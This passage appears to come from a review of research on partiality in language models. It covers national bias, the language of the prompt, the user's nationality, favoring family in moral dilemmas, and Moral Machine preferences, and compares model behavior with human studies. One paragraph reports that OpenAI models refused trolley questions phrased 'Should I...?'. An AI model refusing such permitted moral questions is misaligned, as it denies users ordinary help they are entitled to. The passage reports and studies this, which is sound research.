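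Results on disputes between countries are less consistent. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave four models neutral descriptions of historical events, each with two opposing national viewpoints, and asked which viewpoint was correct. The table shows the models' answers, in percent, for 14 events involving the United States and China. The researchers asked about each event three times.

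| Model | Developer's country | American view | Chinese view | Both equally correct | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 81.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 28.6 | 23.8 | 42.9 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | China | 31.0 | 21.4 | 38.1 | 9.5 |
| GigaChat-Max | Russia | 71.4 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 0.0 |

To separate own-group favoritism from skew here, one can treat the models as judges from two countries and count only the answers that took a side. GPT-4o-mini sided with the United States in 81% of cases and Qwen in 59%. Own-group favoritism is therefore (81 − 59) / 2 = 11 points, and the skew toward the United States is (81 + 59) / 2 − 50 = 20 points. But replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama, which sided with the United States in 55% of cases, gives an own-group favoritism of −2 points and a skew of 7. The two American models differ so much that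 the developer's nationality explains little here. The Russian model also preferred the American view to the Soviet one in 64% of its answers about those two countries.

A model could also prefer the American view without being partial, because that side may have had the better case or the researchers may have stated it more persuasively. When the researchers attached each country's name to the other's viewpoint, GPT-4o-mini called both positions wrong in 43% of its answers, up from none. It was evidently responding to the content of the statements as well as to the names.

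These models are now old, but newer ones don't follow a simple national pattern either. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, tested Chinese, American and other models on hundreds of politically sensitive questions. Some Chinese models readily criticized the Chinese government. For example, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and listed documented areas of abuse.

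Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, swapped the countries in otherwise identical scenarios so that neither country would have the better case overall. In one scenario, a country's armed forces bomb an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 civilians from another country die. Seven open-weight models classified such acts under international law, rated their severity, and argued for each side. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored, from 0 to 15, how differently each model had treated the two versions.

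Every model was less even-handed about countries in conflict or tension than about peaceful or fictional pairs, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The two Chinese Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved, scoring 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on those pairs than on other pairs in conflict or tension. The difference was at most 0.55 points for every other model, including MiniMax, which is also Chinese.

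However, a model can treat two countries unevenly without favoring the home country. Sometimes a model answered normally when one country was the attacker but objected that the scenario was unrealistic when the other was. One of the two Qwen models pointed out that Yemen's forces have no means of dropping 2,000-pound bombs, which is a claim about fact rather than a preference for Yemen. The larger Qwen model raised such one-sided objections in 14% of the main scenarios, and the smaller one in 22%.

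Across all seven models, the United States came out better than China in 76% of the comparisons that had a clear direction. This lean may come partly from the judge, Claude. In a subset of the answers, Claude favored the United States 79% of the time when it could see the countries' names and 54% when the researchers hid them. Hiding the names also removes information that could legitimately affect an analysis, so the correct figure is uncertain. The lean toward Ukraine over Russia fell less when the names were hidden, from 82% to 72%.

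### The language of the prompt

A model could also favor the country whose language it is using, as a compatriot would. It would then favor China in Chinese and France in French, just as different human judges favor different groups.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *7 Points to Tsinghua but 10 Points to 清华?*, tested this by having GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as advisors and score three universities, travel destinations or cities to move to, each out of 10. They gave the same prompts in English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and German. In the example behind the title, GPT-3.5 gave Tsinghua University in Beijing 7 points in English and 10 in Chinese.

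A country's local bias is its average score in its own language minus its average across all six languages. For universities, GPT-4's bias was 0.52 points for China, 0.33 for South Korea and 0.26 for France, but almost zero for the United States and the United Kingdom. Claude's was about half a point each for China, Japan and South Korea. Having the model explain its analysis before scoring did not reliably reduce the bias, and it raised GPT-3.5's bias toward Chinese universities from 0.19 to 0.68.

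A half-point difference can decide between two closely rated universities, but some of it may not be favoritism. A student who writes in Chinese is more likely to be able to study in Chinese, which is a good reason to recommend Tsinghua more warmly, and a human advisor might do the same. The study cannot separate this kind of tailoring from the effect of Chinese training text that portrays China more favorably.

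There is less reason to tailor ratings of politicians to the user, since a leader's record doesn't depend on who is asking. Chang and colleagues found that DeepSeek rated Xi and China more favorably in Chinese than in English, and that GPT-4o showed a broadly similar pattern across languages. Because an American model showed it too, the developer's loyalties probably don't explain the pattern. More likely, models absorb different news coverage and political assumptions from the text in each language.

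### The user's nationality

The third candidate for a model's own country is the user's country. Developers train assistants to please their users, and a user may be pleased to hear that their country is in the right. If models adopted each user's country as their own, they would reproduce national parochialism, favoring whichever country the user came from.

Abboud and colleagues tested whether models favor the user's country. They added a line to their war scenarios identifying the user as a law student from the attacking country, from the country under attack, or with no country given. Claude compared the answers without seeing this line and judged which was more favorable to the attacker. Each model's index is the share of answer pairs that shifted toward the user's country minus the share that shifted away from it, so it runs from −1 to 1.

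The index was between 0.03 and 0.12 for all seven models, and only Qwen3.5-397B's 0.12 was statistically significant. In that model, 21% of pairs shifted toward the user's country and 9% shifted away. MiniMax had more shifts toward the user's country (33%), but also many more in the other direction (23%).

Although the net effect was small, answers to users from the two opposing countries differed by an average of 2.1 to 4.2 points on the 0-to-15 scale, depending on the model. Much of this difference may be unrelated to nationality, since just rewording the first line of a scenario prompt changed answers by about 2.5 points. A clearer pattern was that both Qwen models judged the attacker more gently when the user came from the attacking country than when the user gave no nationality. No model became significantly harsher on the attacker when the user came from the country under attack.

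All the prompts were in English. A real user from Russia or China may write in Russian or Chinese, and the effects of language and stated nationality could then add up.

An explicit instruction has a far stronger effect than a stated nationality. When Salnikov and colleagues told their models to answer as "a Chinese patriot", all four chose the Chinese view of the disputes with the United States in at least 92% of cases. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 19% to 95%. The models can therefore take a country's side, but in Abboud and colleagues' test they mostly did not do so in response to a user's stated nationality.

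### Governments and their citizens

Much of this evidence concerns governments and their leaders. Someone can think badly of a government and still value its citizens as highly as anyone else's. A low rating for press freedom may reflect concern for the journalists the government imprisons. Ozerov's measure of "pro-China lean" counts agreement with official positions and favorable descriptions of the government, so a model could score at either extreme without giving Chinese people more or less weight than others.

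The same problem affects the most direct attempt to find out which countries models favor. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, presents models' rankings of people, companies and countries. The country rankings cover four models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. For every pair of countries, the researchers ask the model whose growing influence it would welcome more, and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. The model gives a brief reason and picks one. The researchers present each pair in both orders.

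A statistical model then converts the wins and losses into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A country rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their pairings, and one rated 400 points above should win about 91%. These ratings show the order of a language model's preferences well, but they can exaggerate the strength of those preferences because they come from forced choices.

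Phan and colleagues report clear differences in whom the models favor and trust. But a model that favors more influence for Norway than for North Korea would not necessarily rescue a Norwegian first. Its preference may reflect a prediction that North Korea's government would use its power badly, including against North Koreans. Measuring how a model weighs citizens of different countries requires giving it a choice between them, as in studies that infer how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another.

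The severity ratings in Abboud and colleagues' scenarios come closer to this, because the victims have nationalities. For countries in conflict or tension, swapping attacker and victim changed the rating by an average of 0.37 points on a 10-point scale, compared with 0.22 for peaceful and fictional countries. The difference is small, but most ratings were so close to 10 that they left little room for a larger one. The swap also changes both the attacker and the victims, so the ratings can't show which of them matters. If a model gives a higher rating when Russia bombs Ukrainians than when Ukraine bombs Russians, it could be giving more weight to Ukrainian victims or judging Russia's army more harshly.

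### How the models compare with people

The models share a skew toward the West and show some favoritism toward their developers' countries, but the shared skew is more consistent. In the 2025 tests, models from four countries generally preferred Western leaders or viewpoints to Chinese and Russian ones, as one would expect if they had learned from much the same text. The clearest sign that a developer's country has an influence is the Chinese models' leniency toward China, and even that varies from one Chinese model to another. The favored country also changes with the language used, which resembles own-group favoritism if speaking a language counts as belonging to a group. The user's nationality has little effect.

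Romano and colleagues' d of 0.22 has no direct equivalent among these results. It measures how much people favor compatriots over everyone else, and leaves out any shared tendency to favor some nationalities over others, such as people everywhere being more generous to Swedes than to Nigerians. It therefore doesn't cover the kind of bias that the models show most consistently.

The lack of real stakes is a smaller obstacle to comparing models with people than it may seem, because most of the human participants were also dividing imaginary money. In Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to play for real payments, and favoritism was no different. But the participants had a nationality of their own and a particular person to give to, whereas the models were mostly judging states.

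Both studies measure how often a response leans toward or away from a country, so their results for the user's nationality can be roughly compared. Among people, 48% favored compatriots and 32% favored others, a net lean of 16 points. The models' net lean toward the user's country was 3 to 12 points, so they look somewhat less parochial than people. But the human figure is based on how people divided money, and the model figure on how many pairs of legal analyses differed enough for a judge to notice. A proper test would have models play Romano and colleagues' game while varying the language, the user's nationality and the partner's nationality. This would distinguish favoring the user's compatriots from favoring the same countries whatever the user's nationality.

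## Favoring family and friends over strangers

Few people would criticize a judge for being neutral between the Blue and Gold groups, or between two nationalities, but many would object to neutrality between one's own child and a stranger's. The philosopher Richard Arneson observes that most people believe morality requires partiality toward those near and dear, although it is less clear whether this extends to distant kin, neighbors or compatriots. A model that gives relatives no extra weight may therefore depart from common morality.

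Language models have no relatives, so researchers either ask a model to play a person with a family or ask it about someone else's brother or friend. The favored person then depends on who is in the story, so any partiality is own-group favoritism adopted from a character rather than a skew toward the same people every time.

### Breaking a rule for someone close

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) introduces Contextual MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a common moral rule such as "Do not kill". In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family" and changes nothing else. A consequentialist version adds that killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes, and an emotional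 version adds the hostages' terrified screams.

The researchers gave 22 models 302 base dilemmas and their variants, 178 of them relational. Each model answered every version 60 times, across three wordings of the question and both orders of the options. For comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, each seeing only one version of any dilemma. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of rule-breaking answers.

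| Change to the dilemma | People | 15 open-weight models | 7 closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone close is at risk (relational) | 12.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| Vivid suffering (emotional) | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
| Benefits spelled out (consequentialist) | 8.3 | 11.1 | 9.1 |

When someone close was at risk, the share of people who chose to break the rule rose from 57% to 69%. This was the largest of the three shifts in people. Across the 22 models it was the smallest on average, at about 5 points. The order in people could be due to chance, because the shifts' 95% intervals overlap heavily (5 to 19 points for this relational shift and 4 to 13 for the consequentialist one).

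The models also differ widely from one another. The relational shift averaged only 3.1 points among the half of the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It averaged 10.7, close to the human figure, for the two largest open-weight models, both versions of DeepSeek-V3. But the closed GPT-5.1 shifted by only 4.7 points, or 3.3 when it reasoned before answering. Sensitivity to context in general has grown in newer open-weight models and declined in newer closed ones, so better models will not necessarily become more like people in this respect.

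The comparison is also difficult because the models answered many more dilemmas than the people did. The human survey covered only four of the ten moral rules. On those four, the models' average relational shift was 4.1 points for killing, 4.5 for breaking the law, 6.2 for neglecting a duty and 8.4 for taking away someone's freedom. All four are below 12.2, but two are above the lower end of the human interval. The models probably favor relatives less than these participants did, though a larger survey could shrink the gap considerably.

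The instructions may also have widened the gap. Sauter and Schirmer told participants to go with their gut feeling, and they note that intuition responds more to emotion and relationships, while weighing consequences takes deliberation. People with time to think might therefore favor their relatives less. The participants were mostly young Europeans, and the questions were in English.

Models and people also differ in when they favor someone close. Ranking the dilemmas by how much a relationship shifted judgments gave different orders for models and people. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across the models, where 1 would be a perfect match. People's judgments shifted most when closeness made them responsible for someone's care, such as when deciding whether to break a law for a parent. Many models gave such ties less weight than people did, but often gave a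 family tie more weight when people thought a professional duty came first. A model can therefore be less partial than people on average and still favor a relative where most people would not.

### Reporting a friend or relative

In the hostage dilemma, favoring one's family means saving them. People also favor those close to them by protecting them from punishment, at the expense of victims or the public.

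In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) asked 83 Americans recruited online to imagine witnessing seven offenses, from stealing $1 from a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Participants rated how likely they would be to report the offender on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The average was 5.32 for a stranger, 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a close family member. Loyalty made participants less willing to report, but even for family the average was slightly above the midpoint of 4.

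The amount of favoritism depends partly on which value people have in mind. In a second experiment, Waytz and colleagues had 142 people write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who wrote in favor of justice rated their chance of reporting a stranger at 5.48 and a family member at 4.44, a gap of 1.04 points. Among those who wrote in favor of loyalty, the ratings were 5.37 and 3.56, a gap of 1.81. The ratings for strangers barely differed between the two groups. The pattern was similar but weaker in a follow-up with 151 people, which was designed to hide the link between the essays and the questions.

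Warren's *When people close to us behave immorally* (2019) describes ten studies by Aaron Weidman and colleagues, with almost 3,000 participants, in which people leaned toward protecting those close to them even when the crime was especially serious. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* summarizes a 2023 study by West, Huff and Saldana, which also found that witnesses' decisions to report depend on how close they are to the offender.

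*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, published in April 2026, adapted this dilemma for six models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. Someone witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary, and the offender is a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative of the witness. Each crime had four levels of severity. Fraud, for example, ranged from padding a travel expense by $20 to using fabricated paperwork to pad a department's travel budget by $20,000. Varying these details and the wording produced 1,296 prompts, split evenly between three questions: what is right, what people do and what the model itself would do.

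All six models predicted that people would often shield those close to them. The average predicted reporting rate was only about half, and it fell sharply as the offender became closer to the witness. When asked what is right, the models favored reporting more than 90% of the time, and closeness made little difference. They answered similarly when asked what they themselves would do. In one case, the witness's best friend breaks into a home to steal its valuables. The model o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right because personal relationships shouldn't outweigh the duty to act, but it predicted that loyalty would keep people from doing so.

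People, like machines, don't always do what is right. The title of *What we would (but shouldn't) do for those we love* (2021), a study of how people respond to others' crimes, describes this gap. The models differ from people in that what they say they would do matches what they call right. When people say they would hesitate to report a brother, they are predicting how they would act with a relationship at stake. A model has no such relationship, so its answer to "Do you report it?" may be another judgment of what is right.

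The closest comparison is therefore between that third question and Waytz and colleagues' ratings, since both ask what the respondent would do. The models look less partial than people here, but a share of yes-or-no answers can't be converted into an average on a 7-point scale. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* tested its own scenarios on only four people, annotators who judged 80 of them and agreed unanimously on 61%. The models' predictions of human behavior matched the annotators' answers fairly well. But the study describes the annotators as deciding whether each case should be reported, which is closer to the question of what is right. If so, the match is weak evidence that the models are stricter than people in their moral verdicts as well as in their stated intentions.

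The pattern also depends on how developers tune a model. The study tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and in whether the tuning emphasized following instructions or step-by-step reasoning. Depending on the version, they answered that they would report in 53% to 99% of cases. One version judged reporting to be right in 58% of cases but predicted that people would report in 75%.

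### Questionnaires about impartiality and loyalty

Researchers can infer partiality from choices in dilemmas or ask respondents directly whether they endorse it, as they do with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Kahane and colleagues published the scale in 2018 in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four measure instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. The other five measure impartial beneficence, the view that people should help everyone equally, however distant, even if they and those close to them end up worse off.

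The scale measures impartiality separately from willingness to sacrifice one person for several, because that willingness does not show impartiality. *Sidetracked by trolleys* points out that how often people accept such a sacrifice depends strongly on whether the people involved are strangers or family members, a difference an impartial utilitarian would ignore.

Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave the scale to 15 models released in 2023 and 2024. The layout of a rating scale can affect models' answers, so the researchers used six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and repeated each ten times. They compared the models' averages with those of 282 lay people from the 2018 research, who averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence. A sample of 15,420 people from ten Latin American countries averaged 3.88. Both figures are just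 below the midpoint of 4, so people on average mildly reject the impartial view.

Of the 14 models that gave consistent answers on impartial beneficence, 11 scored above 3.65. The table compares smaller or older models with larger or newer ones from the same developer.

| Developer | Smaller or older model | Score | Larger or newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 4.78 | GPT-4 | 3.64 |
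| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku | 4.43 | Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 |
| Meta | Llama 3 8B | 5.49 | Llama 3 70B | 4.01 |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B | 5.58 | Mixtral 8x7B | 4.21 |
| 01.AI | Yi 6B | 5.37 | Yi 34B | 4.63 |

In every pair, the larger or newer model endorsed impartial beneficence less. GPT-4 almost exactly matched the human average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus fell below it. Marraffini and colleagues wrote that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence, which was true of their sample but not of the best models, even then.

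These scores are out of date because developers have replaced all of these models. Newer research has used the scale for other purposes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), for example, used it to test whether models that discussed dilemmas in groups became more impartial than when they answered alone, or merely less reluctant to cause direct harm. Because this compares models with themselves, it does not update the comparison with people.

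The scale is also an imperfect measure of favoritism toward family. Only one of the five statements on impartial beneficence in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, reprinted in *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026), says that people should not favor those who are especially close to them. Others are about whether one must give up a leg to save a life, or a kidney that one could live without. People may disagree with these to protect their own bodies, whereas a model gives up nothing by agreeing. A high score can therefore reflect the view that people owe strangers a great deal, without any objection to putting one's own children first.

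Such answers are also poor evidence of a model's moral theory. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) revisited a finding that GPT-4o was reluctant to divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of several. The model had seemed reluctant because the phrasing "Should I...?" triggered safety refusals. When Himmelreich asked "Is it morally permissible...?", all four OpenAI models tested gave the utilitarian answer. Wording could affect answers to family dilemmas in the same way, since users usually ask what they themselves should do.

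Judgments of disloyalty also bear on partiality. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had 21 models rate 116 short descriptions of bad behavior from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans. The models rated cruelty and unfairness as more wrong than the Americans did, and disloyalty as less wrong. The gap was larger for disloyalty than for any other type of wrongdoing. OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially mildly.

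For almost every developer, the more capable models were further from the human ratings overall, but on the Oxford scale, larger models were closer to the human average. These results are compatible, because a model's answers can call for less self-sacrifice and also give less weight to loyalty. Together, they count against any simple claim that models become more or less like people as they improve.

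Kirgis suggests that training for honesty may explain the result, since loyalty often means concealing something. This would fit the models' tendency to report a friend, but it remains untested. The evidence about family is also indirect, because loyalty in this survey includes loyalty to other groups. In one example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly the company did last year. A model could judge that harmless and still answer that people owe a great deal to their parents.

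### Whether a less partial judge is a better one

Overall, the models seem to give family and friends less weight than people do, which is an improvement only if people give them too much weight.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that people are not wrong to favor family and friends. He considered a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, Williams objected, he has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she is his wife. On this view, close relationships give people reasons to act that don't need justification from an impartial principle, and someone who always looked for that justification first would be a poor spouse or friend.

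Ordinary moral judgments largely support Williams. In *In a moral dilemma, choose the one you love* (2017), participants rated people who acted impartially as less moral than people who favored a loved one, both in life-or-death scenarios and in everyday ones. In *What We Owe to Family* (McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, 2020), participants rated people who helped a stranger as more moral and trustworthy than people who helped a relative. But when people had to choose between the two, participants rated those who helped the stranger as less moral and trustworthy than those who helped the relative.

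*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* mentions Charles Dickens's Mrs. Jellyby, who devotes herself to a distant African tribe while neglecting her own children. But the same research found that people who endorse impartial beneficence tend to have more empathic concern for others, so it may be unfair that observers tend to suspect impartial people of lacking empathy.

Impartialists reply that popular support for favoring family proves little, since many people also favor their compatriots or, in an experiment, a group they joined minutes earlier. William Godwin argued that he should save Archbishop Fénelon from the fire rather than the chambermaid, even if she were his own wife or mother, because being "mine" adds nothing to a person's worth. *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality* explains that utilitarians in this tradition think one should decide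 as if from "the point of view of the universe", without loyalty to oneself or one's group. Partiality also disadvantages some people, because if everyone puts family first, a person with rich and devoted relatives gets plenty of help while an orphan may get none.

R. M. Hare and others developed a more moderate impartialism that accepts most family favoritism. Children do better when particular adults are devoted to them, and parents usually know their own children's needs best. A world in which parents favor their own children may therefore be better for everyone, even if no child matters more than another. This view also partly answers Williams. The husband can act from love without the extra thought, because the impartial principle explains why such love is good to have and does not have to guide each rescue.

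Defenders of partiality reject this explanation. They argue that if a husband's duty to his wife rested on the general benefits of marriage, it would weaken whenever those benefits did, even if nothing had changed between the couple. The two sides disagree about whether a relationship is itself a reason to favor someone or only a useful arrangement. Some philosophers who think it is itself a reason still leave room for strangers. *The Order of Charity*, for instance, defends partiality as essential to ethical decisions and tries to reconcile it with charity toward everyone.

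This dispute matters much less for a judge with no connection to either party. Even if the husband has a special reason to save his wife, a lifeguard who knows neither person does not share it. Williams's argument also gives a program that ranks transplant patients no reason to favor any of them, since it has no personal ties to them. Both sides can therefore agree that a third party should be impartial, as the disinterested ideal observer would be, even if a parent need not be.

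An impartial third party can still accept that other people have special obligations. A judge who holds that any parent may rescue their own child first favors no one, because the verdict about each role stays the same if two parents swap places. A model that tells every user they may put their own family first would also pass this test. The family version of the hostage dilemma casts the model as the relative, so it does not measure partiality in a third party. If the model's answers shift only slightly in that version, they may give little weight to what relatives owe one another, which is a mistake if Williams is right.

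Chatbots have no family or friends, but they often advise people who do, such as a user deciding whether to report a brother. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* warns that advice which consistently plays down loyalty may seem detached from how people live. Such advice may also favor some cultures over others, since many traditions, including parts of East and South Asian ethics, treat duties based on roles and relationships as central to morality.

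But a person with broken bones has the same claim to justice no matter whose brother the attacker is, and few defenders of partiality think that family loyalty outweighs every claim of a stranger. A reasonable advisor might tell the user to talk privately with a brother who padded an expense claim by $20, and to call the police about one who put someone in the hospital. The experiment allowed only yes-or-no answers, so the models couldn't suggest a private talk, which may make them look more rigid than they would be in conversation.

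Developers may be able to adjust how much weight a model gives to relationships. Sauter and Schirmer compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the base and relational versions of their dilemmas. Adding the difference to the model's activity made it more willing to break a rule for someone close, and subtracting it made it less willing. Accuracy on general tests fell by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Sauter and Schirmer suggest reducing this sensitivity in legal AI systems and possibly increasing it in personal assistants. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to adjust, because the same user may ask it to settle a dispute between strangers and then ask for advice about a brother.

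## Choosing between strangers by age, sex and status

Even when everyone in danger is a stranger, a judge may prefer to save a child, a woman or an executive. The largest record of such preferences comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

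In each dilemma, visitors had to choose whether the car stayed on course and killed one group or swerved and killed another. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that included a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session contained 13 dilemmas, two on each of six traits (species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status) and one with random characters. The site also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether the people in danger were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

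The table shows the marginal effect of each of these nine factors. Awad and colleagues give exact figures for age and for staying on course. The others are rounded values from *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024). That paper's human figures for group size and legal crossing vary slightly between passages, and it gives 10 points for sex everywhere except in one passage, which has 30.

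| Preference | Marginal effect (points) | How often people chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 60 | 80% |
| Larger groups over smaller ones | 60–70 | 80–85% |
| Young over old | 49 | 74.5% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 30–40 | 65–70% |
| Executives over homeless people | 30 | 65% |
| Fit over unfit | 20 | 60% |
| Women over men | 10 | 55% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 10 | 55% |
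| Staying on course over swerving | 6 | 53% |

The last column follows from the marginal effects because the dilemmas for each factor set one kind of group against its opposite. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving equal weight to dilemmas with the same kind of people on both sides would halve the effects of age, sex and three other traits. The figures are therefore comparable only with tests that pair characters in the same way.

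In the dilemmas with random characters, people were 15 percentage points more likely to save a girl than an adult, and they saved dogs more often than criminals.

These preferences are mostly skews rather than own-group favoritism. Among the nearly half a million participants who answered questions about themselves, men and women, older and younger people, and richer and poorer people all leaned the same way on every factor. Men preferred to save women, though less strongly than women did, and older participants preferred to save the young. But few of the "older" participants were likely to be elderly, since most visitors were in their twenties and thirties.

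Visitors chose to take part, and about 70% of them were men. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, most of the effects barely changed. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who visit the website and people who don't.

Whether saving the young counts as partiality depends on the reason. Someone may save a child because the child has more years left to live, without valuing each of those years more than a year of an adult's life. A preference for the young also differs from a preference for one sex because everyone who is old was once young, so it can favor and disfavor the same person at different ages. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving nevertheless ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the strongest preferences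 in the data.

### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. They clustered the countries by repeatedly merging those most similar across all nine effects, which produced three large groups.

The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France, and some territories influenced by France. The same clusters appeared among participants who used the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so differences in translation probably don't explain them.

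The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one, and the preference for people of higher status followed the same pattern. Southern participants also favored women and fit people especially strongly and were less inclined than others to put humans before pets. All three clusters gave about the same weight to crossing legally and the same slight advantage to pedestrians.

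Some of this variation correlates with other differences between countries. Participants from more unequal countries treated executives and homeless people more unequally. The preference for women existed in nearly all countries but was stronger where women's health and survival were better relative to men's. The preference for the young was weaker in collectivist cultures, which emphasize respect for older people. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they see rules broken more often. Awad and colleagues do not claim that these correlations are causal.

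The comparison of the clusters uses standardized scores, which show which cluster has the stronger preference but not by how many points. The preference for women suggests that countries often share a preference but differ in its strength. This matters for the comparison with language models, because a model can differ from people in either the strength of a preference or its direction.

### Models on the same dilemmas

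Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the dilemmas into text and gave up to 50,000 of them to each of four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models saved humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do. GPT-4 had both preferences more strongly than people did, and also more strongly preferred to save pedestrians who were crossing legally. Llama 2 slightly favored men, while the other three models favored women more strongly than people did.

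PaLM 2 slightly favored smaller groups, apparently by mistake. When Takemoto asked it to explain its choices, it often answered that they would lead to fewer deaths, although they would lead to more. At least in weak models, a marginal effect can therefore come from misreading the scenario rather than from a preference.

The later study by bin Ahmad and Takemoto covered 52 models released up to the end of 2024. The table shows four of the nine effects for some of the best-known models, in percentage points. A negative figure means the model favored the opposite group. The Claude figures cover Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave similar answers.

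| Judge | Women over men | Fit over unfit | Pedestrians over passengers | Humans over pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 40 | −10 | 50 | over 90 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | −10 | over 50 | 90 |
| Claude 3 Opus and similar | 70 | −50 | −40 | 90 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (latest version tested) | 20 | −30 | 70 | over 70 |

Many models exaggerated at least one human preference, but which one depended on the model. GPT-4o matched humans on sex but favored pedestrians and people who crossed legally (80 points) much more strongly than humans did. On age, GPT-4o and later versions of GPT-3.5 were less partial than humans. GPT-4o's preference for the young was only 20 points, compared with 49 for humans, and the later versions of GPT-3.5 had almost none.

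The three Claude models favored people of lower status by 30 points, while humans favor those of higher status by 30, so the models' preference was as strong as the human one but in the opposite direction. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models may be protecting groups that seem vulnerable, which would also explain why so many models favored the less fit.

Updates could reverse a model's preference. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash favored passengers by 70 points, and a later version favored pedestrians by 70. All the models in the study are now out of date, so its figures are better evidence of how widely models can differ than of what any current model would do.

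The study also measures each model's overall distance from people as the square root of the sum of the squared differences on all nine effects. A version of GPT-4 came closest, at 0.6. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.2, and the smaller Gemma 2 models scored about 2.0. Among open models, larger ones tended to be closer to people.

A short distance from people doesn't mean that a model is impartial, however. Suppose a model ignored age, sex, fitness and status but matched people on the other five factors. Its distance would be

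√(0.49² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.62,

about the same as that of the closest GPT-4. A model that tossed a coin in every dilemma would score between 1.1 and 1.2, so it would look at least as human as Claude 3 Opus. The individual effects are therefore much more informative about partiality than the summary.

### When a lean becomes a rule

People, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus all favor women when choosing between men and women, but to very different degrees. Men survive in 45% of these dilemmas when people decide, 30% when GPT-4 decides and 15% when Claude 3 Opus decides. A model can therefore agree with people about whom to favor and still be far more partial.

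Takemoto suggests that models may be uncompromising because their training often rewards confident predictions. Some of the difference may also come from how people and models were tested. Models read a description of every character, whereas people mainly looked at pictures. Awad and colleagues found larger effects among participants who opened the written descriptions. Takemoto's prompt also asked which outcome was "better for autonomous driving", which may have encouraged models to think about traffic rules.

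The human average alone also can't distinguish a population of people with mild preferences from a divided population with strict ones, and this difference matters when one model replaces many judges. The marginal effect would be 10 points if each person saved women 55% of the time, but it would also be 10 points if 55% of people always saved women and 45% always saved men.

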